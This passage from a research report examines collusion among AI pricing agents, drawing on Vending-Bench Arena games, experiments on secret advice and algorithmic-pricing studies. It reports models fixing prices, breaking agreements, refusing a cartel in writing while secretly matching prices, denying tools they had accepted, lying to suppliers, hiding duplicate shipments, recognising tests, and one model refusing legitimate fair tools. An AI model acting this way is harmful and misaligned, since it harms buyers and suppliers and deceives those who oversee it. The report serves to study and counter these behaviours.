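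| Model | Offer calls the tool unfair | Neutral offer | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 81% / 83% |

Both models that had refused the unfair tools often accepted them under the neutral offer, which didn't call the tools unfair or use adversarial language. The offer still described access as private and exclusive, so the agents could have inferred that the tools were unfair. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed only the statement that the tools were unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both. Qwen2.5-72B still refused the channel but accepted the advice 86% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were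 just as sensitive to wording, and some denied accepting tools that the record showed they had accepted. People who want an agent to collude have no reason to warn it that collusion is unfair, so the neutral offer is probably the more realistic test.

The agents' goal affected how some models behaved. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with publicly available weights behaved as before.

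Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools that were open to all players on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it distinguished fair offers from unfair ones when the offer made the difference plain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well as the unfair ones. If the test had included only the unfair offer, both models would have received the same perfect score, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also turning down legitimate help.

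Agents willing to collude did not always succeed, because their chosen partner could refuse. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret advice in 97% of cases. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts ended in an alliance. Refusals can't provide this protection when all the agents run on a model that accepts.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small models to measure the effect on the other players. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without it, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Nearly three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river, and their total scores barely grew after the alliance formed.

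Zeng and Rudzicz summarise these effects with an index that equals 1 when all players have the same score. In Liar's Bar, the index was 0.74 without the private channel and 0.60 with it. In Cleanup, it was 0.94 without the channel and 0.67 with it. But the index does not measure how much outsiders lost. Suppose four players each score 10. If two collude and rise to 20 while the others stay at 10, the index falls to 0.83. It also falls to 0.83 if the colluders stay at 10 and the others drop to 5. A better measure would compare the outsiders' own scores with and without the private channel.

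### The Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs has run the longest series of tests in which agents can collude. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers' complaints. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own bank balance at the end of the year.

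Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price agreement in February 2026. The price of water rose to $3, and Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the agent as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!"

Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, fixed prices less often. In one run, it joined an agreement and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. That is more than the median overcharge of 23% among human cartels, but the 34% is measured from the agent's own earlier price, which may not have been competitive. Opus 4.8 also used reciprocity openly. When a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that the rival would lose a price war, and promised to hold its own prices if the rival restored the old ones. Andon Labs notes that when Opus 4.8 declined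 to collude, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid a penalty. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

In June, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing in the five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate business simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. This does not explain the whole difference, because the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

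Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered it under the name "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that it once refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A tester who counted only agreements would have recorded that refusal as good behaviour.

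In the July games, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Had the agreement lasted, buyers would have paid 65 cents a bottle more than if competition had brought the price down to cost. A one-cent cut saves them almost nothing unless the other sellers respond with larger cuts.

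Andon Labs counted eleven agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Yet Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Because it readily made and broke agreements, the number of games with a cartel is a poor measure of how long buyers paid more.

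Opus 5 also found a way to control prices without reciprocity, by going into wholesale and offering competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Anthropic had rated Opus 5 less prone to misconduct than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in its tests before release. TechFeed describes these tests as standard audits, and a good result in such an audit evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in a market.

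In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. None of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and ended with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol didn't need a cartel to win, but the games can't show whether all three models would have earned more with one.

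### How these tests can mislead

**Extreme instructions.** An agent told that only its bank balance counts may treat this as permission to break rules. If it forms a cartel under such instructions, that shows what it will do for a principal who asks for profit and sets no limits. Some principals will give such instructions, out of greed or carelessness, but the result is weak evidence about how the same agent would act in a company that tells it to obey the law. Results from the tests described here differ on how much the goal matters. GPT-4.1 became much less willing to accept secret advice when it had no goal to maximise, while many other models accepted it just as often. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high when given a fairly ordinary business goal.

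Opus 5.5 did not collude in any of its four games, but four games are too few to rule out fairly frequent collusion. A model that colludes in half of its games still has a 1 in 16 chance of not colluding in any of four. Opus 5.5's thirty or so rejections add less evidence than they seem to, because an agent that has decided against collusion can stick to that decision for the rest of the game.

The drop from six games out of six with Opus 5 to none out of four with Opus 5.5 is much too large to plausibly be chance, but the opponents also changed. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor, whereas Opus 5.5 played against two models that did not collude either. To compare the two Claude models fairly, Andon Labs would have to test both against the same opponents.

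Repeating a test more times helps only if the repetitions vary. Zeng and Rudzicz offered each tool to four small models 500 times in the same words, and all four accepted every time. But one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, never accepted the private channel when the offer no longer presented it as coming from the game's designer, which repeating the original offer would not have revealed. A company with a limited budget would learn more from running fifty different wordings ten times each than from running one wording 500 times.

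Readers can also misread the results by confusing the two versions of Vending-Bench. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 as the result of a competitive year, but Andon Labs lists that figure for the version in which the agent runs its machine alone, with nobody to collude with. The figure is therefore not evidence that Opus 5 profited from its cartels.

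**A collusion test does not count some harms to outsiders.** Opus 5.5 stayed out of cartels but lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. In one email, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than the real price. In another run, a supplier refused to give it discounts. It told a new supplier that the first one charged the discounted prices, and the new supplier matched them. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it sold stock it had promised to take off sale. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

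None of this requires cooperation between agents, so a collusion score doesn't measure it. Andon Labs found it because its staff also read the agents' emails and private reasoning. They count a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. A test of collusion needs an equally clear rule, for example on whether copying a rival's price increase without an agreement counts as collusion.

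Customers who don't get their money back are worse off whether or not the agent fixes prices. A test for a company that plans to use an agent should therefore add up the losses of everyone who deals with the agent, including suppliers. An agent that doesn't collude could even make up the lost profit at the expense of people whose losses the test doesn't measure, though the September games do not show that Opus 5.5 did this.

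An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may look worse or better in a test than it would be in real use, and the overall result doesn't show which. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that thinks this way may behave better with real customers. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that the simulation might punish collusion, and avoided it for that reason. Such an agent may behave worse in a real market if it thinks nobody is watching.

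The problem is growing as models learn more about the tests. In November 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized it was being tested when it ran a vending machine alone. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model remembered from a paper on the benchmark that each product had a fixed reference price and sales level. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth.

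A tester can read the agents' reasoning and separately report the runs in which they mention a simulation. But an agent may suspect it is in a simulation without writing that down, and the runs in which it becomes suspicious may differ from the others in other ways. Andon Labs' Petersson also objects to the assumption that bad behaviour is harmless if the agent knows that nothing is real. People can tell a video game from real life, but Petersson thinks nobody has established whether AI models can, TechFeed reports.

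Testing agents in real markets would avoid the problem but could harm real buyers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer contest, AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Early entries such as Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs sell such different things that they have little reason to fix prices with each other. A real-world test of collusion would need agents that sell the same product to the same customers.

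## Telling reciprocity apart from other causes of the same outcome

Suppose a competition authority finds that the two oil sellers' agents both keep charging $60 a drum. Each agent may keep its price up because it expects the other to punish a cut. But two agents that never react to each other could also end up at $60, for example because both stopped trying lower prices before learning that undercutting is more profitable. Households lose $2,400 a week in either case, but the remedy differs. Hiding each seller's prices from the other should bring the price down if the threat of retaliation is keeping it up, but may change nothing if neither agent reacts to the other.

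### Forcing one agent to cheat

Until somebody cheats, an agent that would punish cheating behaves just like one that would ignore it, so price records alone rarely show whether reciprocity is keeping prices up. The standard test therefore makes one agent cheat. Once prices have settled, the tester overrides that agent's price with a lower one for a single round and watches what all the agents do. If reciprocity keeps the price up, the others should cut their prices too, and the agent that cheated should end up with less than it would have earned by cooperating. The old price often returns afterwards.

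Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made this test well known. Their sellers used Q-learning, a much simpler method than a language model. A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. Here, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. The score estimates all the profit that will follow from charging that price now, with later profit discounted. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

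new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest round changes a score. Suppose two oil sellers both charged 60 last week, and one seller's program gives its highest score, 15,000, to charging 60 again. Both sellers charge 60, and the program earns 800. With α at 0.15 and the discount factor δ at 0.95, the score rises to 15,007.5. Earning 800 every week is worth 16,000 with this discounting, so the score takes many such weeks to approach its true value. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random to learn about the others. These random choices become rarer over time.

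Calvano and colleagues let two such programs choose among 15 prices, in the market that Fish and colleagues later used for GPT-4. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Once their behaviour settled, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring.

The researchers then forced one program to undercut for one round. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The program that undercut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. The price wars were mild, and prices stayed well above the competitive level. No program used grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that programs that experiment will eventually undercut by chance, so a pair using grim trigger would get stuck in a long price war.

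The researchers also separately removed two conditions that reciprocity needs, memory of past prices and a high enough discount factor. Programs without memory earned little more than competitive profits. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, below the roughly 0.4 that grim trigger requires in this market, the extra profit dropped from over 80% to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

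### How the test can mislead

A seller may cut its price after being undercut without meaning to punish its rival. If one oil seller drops its price from 60 to 50, the other loses all its customers. The second seller can win them back by charging just under 50, which would earn it almost 1,500 that week, so even an agent that cared only about that week's profit would do this. If the second seller drops to 30 instead, it earns only 700, giving up profit now to make the first seller worse off.

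Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, measured how much of the apparent punishment for price cuts was ordinary competition. They used agents that set prices from a Q-learning table, and compared each rival's response to a cut with that of a seller who cares only about the current round. In three of the four versions where agents could see each other's prices, ordinary competition explained between a third and a half of the response, counting only cases where the rival could detect the cut. In the fourth, ordinary competition predicted a larger response than the one observed. The planned test of whether agents that always faced the same partner learned to punish more was inconclusive. The correction for ordinary competition can also remove too much, because real punishment keeps the cheat's price low and the method subtracts ordinary reactions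 to that low price.

A price cut followed by a short price war and a return to high prices doesn't prove that reciprocity keeps prices high. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with two sellers, A and B, that can charge only a high or a low price. Both charge the high price unless A alone undercut last week, in which case both charge the low price. If a tester forces A to undercut, both prices are low the following week and high again the week after. With the paper's payoffs, A loses from the forced cut at any discount factor above 0.27. Yet A never responds when B undercuts, so B could undercut every week without punishment. Forcing B to undercut would reveal this, so a tester should force each seller to undercut in turn.

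In that example, A punishes itself by charging a low price in the second week. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that learning programs can keep prices high through self-punishment, without reacting to their rivals. An investigator who only checked whether a program uses rivals' prices would miss this. The same paper proposes holding the rivals' rules fixed and letting one program learn again. If the program finds a more profitable rule, the original prices were probably not competitive. This test can detect high prices but not identify their cause.

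### Estimating strategies from play

A forced cut shows how an agent responds to one event. A researcher can estimate the agent's whole strategy from records of many rounds that include some defections. The table shows what four simple strategies do, depending on what happened in the previous round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this agent defected | Both defected |
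|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger, remembering one round | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

When one of two agents using win-stay, lose-shift defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. This pattern is much like the short price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed.

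In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues applied a method economists had developed for studying people. The researcher lists possible strategies, works out the choice each one implies after every history in the data, and estimates which mix of strategies best explains the actual choices. The method can only find strategies that are on the list. With Q-learning programs, researchers can check the estimates against the programs' score tables, and Kasberger and colleagues found the estimates accurate.

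The programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the Stavanger students' game, except that the reward for mutual cooperation varied. The discount factor and the number of rounds the programs remembered also varied. The programs cooperated only where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and more often when the reward or the discount factor was higher. When people cooperate in such experiments, they mostly use Tit for Tat and grim trigger. The programs used win-stay, lose-shift as well as Tit for Tat, but hardly ever grim trigger.

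ChatGPT behaved differently when Kasberger and colleagues had it play the same games. It used several cooperative strategies, including Tit for Tat, but the reward and the discount factor made little difference to how often it cooperated. That was a 2024 model, and newer ones may base their choices more on calculation. Still, a language model may reciprocate even when the discount factor is below the critical value, so changing the incentives may not stop it.

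### Learners that stop experimenting too early

Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that high profits in one simulated financial market had two different causes. Their trading programs had information about an asset's value that other investors lacked. If the programs all traded heavily on it, the price would soon reflect the information and their profits would shrink. They learned to trade less heavily without communicating with each other.

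Goldstein (2026) explained in a presentation for a European Central Bank forum that why the programs held back depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they used price triggers, punishing each other when the price suggested that someone had traded too heavily. When there was a lot, they held back because of a bias in learning. A bold trade that is profitable on average can lose money a few times through bad luck. The program then gives that trade a lower score, and if it stops trying the trade, it never corrects that score. Goldstein calls the first cause "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The effect of random trading fits the earlier calculation for sellers that cannot see each other's discounts, in which frequent errors made the threat of a price war useless. Other investors are worse off in either case, because trading becomes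 harder and prices carry less information.

The telltale sign of artificial stupidity is a profitable opportunity that no program takes. Fortune (2025) reports that the programs kept trading cautiously even when bolder trades looked more profitable. If a tester forced one program to trade boldly, it should earn more, and the others should not punish it.

Calvano and colleagues argue that such mistakes should not worry competition authorities much, because companies would soon drop software that makes them. But when all the programs make the same mistake, their principals all earn more than if the programs had learned correctly, so a principal that looks only at its profits would have little reason to change anything.

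Arslan and colleagues found high prices even where punishment was impossible. In half of their conditions, the program that set the price could not see what the rival charged. In those conditions, agents that always met the same partner earned 53% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, compared with 23% for agents that changed partners. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference appeared in all ten pairs of runs. At 80% of the starting points for the permanent pairs, one agent could have gained immediately by cutting its price, and the other would not have responded.

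One possible explanation for the high prices is that learners that meet repeatedly push up each other's scores by accident. If one tries a high price, the other earns more that round whatever it charges, and attributes the gain to its own current price. About half of the predictions derived from this idea held, so the cause is still uncertain. Whatever the cause, testing only for punishment would have missed these prices, while checking for profitable price cuts would have caught most of them.

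How a program learns and experiments also matters. According to den Boer and colleagues, John Asker and his co-authors found that prices became competitive when programs also updated the scores of prices they had not charged, using what those prices would have earned. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that random experiments lead to genuine collusion among programs that update only the score of the price they charged.

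### Copies of one model making the same choice

Two agents that run on the same language model may choose the same price because they reason alike. The clearest evidence comes from the first round, when no agent has seen another's price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, using the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude agent at 2.50. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

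In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, the price stayed at 3.00. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. No sensible cartel would choose a price this bad for its own members, so a price far above the monopoly level is a sign that the agents have copied each other's mistake. Their own explanations are poor evidence of why they charge it.

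It doesn't follow that sellers should use different models. Lee compared markets with one, two and all four models, running each combination 20 times. In the selected results below, sellers' extra profit is 0% at competitive prices and 100% at monopoly prices. The buyers' column shows what share buyers keep of the surplus that a monopoly would take from them, so it is 100% at competitive prices and 0% at monopoly prices.

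| Models in the market | Sellers' extra profit | Surplus buyers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 21% |
| Gemini only | 72% | −19% |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 76% |
| GPT only | −15% | −11% |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | −1% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 32% |
| All four | 2% | 94% |

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Sellers did best in the market that combined Gemini and Claude, while buyers did well in the market with all four models. Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets were not clearly less collusive than markets with one model. An investigator who looked only at profits would misread the GPT-only markets. Sellers there earned less than they would have by competing, because their prices had drifted so high that many customers stopped buying.

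The same caution applies to Anthropic's pricing game, in which agents matched each other's prices to the penny. A tester could replace one copy with a different model, or ask each copy for an opening price before it sees any others. If the copies independently choose the same high price, they don't need a threat to reach it, although a threat could still help maintain it.

### Price leaders that do not hit back

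When one seller keeps its price high, others can charge slightly less and take more of the customers. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. As a result, each DeepSeek seller earned more profit than each Gemini seller, by about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

Reciprocity would require Gemini agents to respond when another seller undercuts them. Across all of Lee's markets, they cut their price after about half of new undercuts in rounds 2 to 30, but after only 22% in later rounds. The figure for Claude agents fell from 54% to 18%. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 a round instead of 0.20 if the other three did not respond and stayed at the monopoly price.

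These results suggest that inertia did more than fear of punishment to keep the later prices high. But Lee recorded only price cuts that the agents chose to make and did not force any. An agent may ignore a cut of a few cents and still respond to a large one. The responses in the early rounds could also have discouraged larger cuts later. A tester should therefore force both small and large cuts, early and late in the game.

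The leader's profits don't reveal its role, because it earns less than its followers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in a market with identical goods, such as oil. One agent sets a high price, its rival learns to charge just below it, and the first agent occasionally cuts its own price to win back customers before raising it again. Someone who saw only one of these cuts might mistake it for punishment. To tell punishment from an attempt to win back customers, the tester needs to know whether the cuts come only after cheating.

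### Habits that outlast their reward

Agents may also continue to cooperate after they stop gaining from it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work, and whose rewards encouraged them to approve it without the evidence that the rules required. Once a pair was used to doing this, Cahyono told them that the rewards had stopped, but most pairs carried on. Erasing both agents' memories ended the practice. Replacing only one agent did not break the other's habit, and the practice often returned if the rewards continued.

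Erasing agents' memories cannot by itself distinguish habit from reciprocity, because an agent needs memory both to follow a habit and to punish cheating. A more informative test is to tell the oil sellers' agents that this is their last week of setting prices. A self-interested agent should then undercut the others, so one that keeps its price at 60 must have another reason, such as habit.

Cahyono's main experiment did not involve prices. Cahyono also ran trials in two simulated markets, but new agents there did not start out competing, so these trials could not separate a learned habit from reluctance to change. It is therefore unclear how common such habits are among pricing agents.

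### The sceptics' case

Several economists and mathematicians have doubted that pricing programs would learn to collude by themselves in real markets. As den Boer and colleagues report, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis argued in 2018 that sellers find it hard to settle on a common price and that algorithms cannot overcome this. Ulrich Schwalbe argued in 2019 that the apparent collusion in experiments arose because the algorithms were simple.

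Den Boer and colleagues found that in a version of Q-learning with only two prices, cooperation could not be an equilibrium for about the first 6,600 rounds, because the programs still experimented too much. More than half of the pairs eventually settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. With 15 prices, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings, which would take more than 2,300 years if they changed prices daily. At their discount factor of 0.95, almost all of a company's discounted profit comes from the first 165 rounds, and the programs choose at random in more than 164 of them.

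A company would also have a good reason to use an algorithm other than Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues had Q-learning compete with Exp3, a well-known learning method that needs no memory of rivals' prices. At a very high discount factor, two Q-learning sellers each earned 49% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When one switched to Exp3, its share rose to 62%, while the remaining Q-learning seller's fell to 26%.

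The objection that pricing algorithms learn too slowly to reach high prices largely doesn't apply to language models. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 rounds. In Lee's experiment, most of the markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds, or a month of daily prices. Bichler and colleagues found that ordinary learning programs with limited feedback needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to approach competitive prices, and that language models could exploit them in the meantime. Language models already have ideas about pricing from their training, so they don't have to discover everything by trial and error in the market.

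In Bichler and colleagues' tests, language models earned more than Exp3 and similar programs, but the advantage largely disappeared against programs that could see the rival's price and work out what every other price would have earned. Online sellers can often see each other's prices, so such programs are a realistic alternative to language models.

**Coordination.** Claude-only markets settled on a single high price within 10 to 15 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms cannot coordinate. But when all four of Lee's sellers used different models, half of the 20 runs ended near competitive profits and only 5 settled. The broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena suggest that agreeing on a price is easier than sticking to it. Kühn and Tadelis's objection is therefore still reasonable for markets with varied agents.

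The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues' agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. Agents that saw only a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Both set-ups are plausible, and no experiment described here establishes which is more common in real markets.

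The later experiments found more ways for prices to rise without punishment, which strengthens Den Boer and colleagues' warning against inferring collusion from high prices.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

An authority can seldom order a company to undercut its rivals as an experiment, but it can ask for copies of the agents and test them in a simulated market. It should check costs first, since a price that has risen only because oil is more expensive needs no remedy. It should run all the tests even if the first gives a clear result, because several of the other causes can operate together. For example, copies of one model may choose the same opening price and then punish any agent that undercuts it.

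| Cause | Test result | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | A price cut loses money even if no rival responds | None |
| Reciprocity | Rivals cut by more than ordinary competition explains, cheating does not pay, and cooperation falls when the future matters less | Make rivals' prices harder to see or slower to answer |
| Learners that stopped experimenting | A price cut pays, and rivals do not punish it | Make the software keep experimenting, or learn from prices it did not charge |
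| Copies of one model | Agents choose the same high price before they see any others | Change the model or the instructions, then test the new mix |
| Price leadership | The leader rarely answers small cuts, and its followers earn more than it does | Correct the leader's pricing rule, even though it profits least |
| Habit | Agents keep cooperating after the reward ends but stop when they lose their memory | Remove the original incentive and clear every agent's memory |

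## Changing the rules of the interaction to protect outsiders

Marketplace operators and protocol designers decide what agents can see, whom they meet and what they gain by cheating. Their decisions can break up a cartel like the oil sellers', but the same rules may also apply to agents like the hauliers', whose cooperation saves their customers money.

Blunt rule changes weaken reciprocity wherever it occurs, for example by hiding rivals' moves, shuffling partners, limiting memory, closing communication channels, or making transactions less frequent but larger. Selective rule changes work only, or mainly, where cooperation harms outsiders. For instance, a platform might reward the first colluding agent to confess, favour sellers that cut their prices, act on buyers' complaints, or let buyers fund a new competitor.

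*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods people use against human cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance. It proposes versions of each for AI agents but tests none of them. It calls the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the "boundary problem". A designer can avoid this problem by using measures that don't distinguish between the two, but such measures also hinder useful cooperation.

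### Levers that weaken all reciprocity

Suppose a buyer places one order worth m ordinary weeks of trade, and ordinary weeks follow. An oil seller that cheats on the large order gains 800m at once and loses 800 in each later week. Cheating does not pay if

800m ≤ 800δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ m/(1 + m).

A haulier that cheats on such an order gains 100m and loses about 89 in each later week, so its critical discount factor is about m/(0.89 + m). The table compares this change with two others.

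| Change to the rules | Critical discount factor, oil sellers | Critical discount factor, hauliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| One order worth nine ordinary weeks | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| A partner drawn at random from ten each week | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Moves partly hidden | 0.91 | 0.93 |

In the third row, an agent that cheats a partner meets that partner again only one week in ten, and its other partners don't know about the cheating. The fourth row uses the earlier error rates, 30% after cheating and 10% after an honest week. In every row, the hauliers need slightly more patience than the oil sellers, so a designer who gradually weakened reciprocity would end the hauliers' useful cooperation before the oil sellers' cooperation.

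**Large orders.** A large order may not work against patient companies. If the oil sellers discount future profits only by 5% annual interest, the order would have to be worth about 20 years of ordinary trade. Selling oil once a year instead of every week would not be enough either, because δ would fall only to about 0.95. Large orders are more useful against agents whose instructions make them care mainly about the near future.

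Large orders protect buyers only if the buyers choose when to use them. The households could pool a winter's orders and ask each seller for one bid, while the hauliers' customers kept sending pallets every week. If the platform forced all trade into large lots, it would put both kinds of cooperation at risk. The sellers can respond to pooled orders by taking turns to win, or by having the winner buy half the oil from the loser. Households also need somewhere to store a winter's supply.

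**Hidden moves.** Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who argues that open auctions with rising bids help cartels because bidders can signal to each other and punish cheating immediately. With sealed bids, a cartel member can cheat before the others notice. In 2016, the European Commission used a narrower remedy in container shipping and had companies stop announcing price increases they were not committed to. Customers lose little from this, since they can't buy at a price the company may never charge. Hiding actual prices hurts them more, because it also stops them from comparing offers.

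Closing channels has similar limits. Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices through a public listings board after they lost their private channel, and Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might also signal through the timing or order of their actions. Closing channels can also block necessary messages, such as the hauliers' agents telling each other when a lorry has broken down.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points, and scored the results on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.07 when they met only once and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When partners changed every round, they scored 0.32, even though each model could see its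 new partner's recent record. The score fell to 0.23 when models could also see the records of their partner's earlier partners.

Shuffling reduced cooperation a good deal, but limiting memory did not. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, it made little difference whether the models saw two, three or four past rounds, and Tit for Tat needs only one. The chance of another round also made little difference, but Tewolde and colleagues varied it only between 70% and 90%, always above the game's critical discount factor of 50%.

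Indiscriminate rule changes can also hurt buyers in markets where the sellers are rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that sellers' algorithms can tacitly coordinate on lower bids for advertising. This lowers the sellers' costs, and buyers can end up paying less than they would without the algorithms. A platform that broke up this coordination would earn more from advertising at buyers' expense.

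None of these rule changes will do much if reciprocity isn't what keeps prices high. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes two language-model agents, one trained against a rival that copied the agent's last price and the other against a rival that cheated. When each agent played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned the same profits, but only the agent trained against the cheating rival punished undercutting. That training produced punishment in only four of nine runs.

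### Rewards for the first insider to confess

Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could do the same with AI agents. The first agent to hand over its records would avoid any penalty, and later ones would get smaller reductions. Somebody would still have to specify which cooperation is forbidden, because the hauliers have nothing to confess if the platform's rules allow theirs.

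The reward for confessing has to make up for the cartel profits a seller gives up. At a discount factor of 0.99, an oil seller's place in the cartel is worth 800/(1 − 0.99) = $80,000. Cheating brings in $1,600 once, so a seller that also confesses needs at least $78,400 more to benefit from leaving. Immunity from a large fine is worth that much only to a seller that expects to be caught, perhaps because it fears that the other will confess first. If each seller is confident that the other will stay silent, the scheme may have no effect.

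Agents that remember who confessed can also refuse to deal with that agent later. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes to prevent this with encrypted reports that hide the whistleblower's identity from the other agents and from the system's manager, who can still pay the reward. An insider must report the plan before the group carries it out. Secrecy doesn't help in a cartel of two, because the other member knows who reported it.

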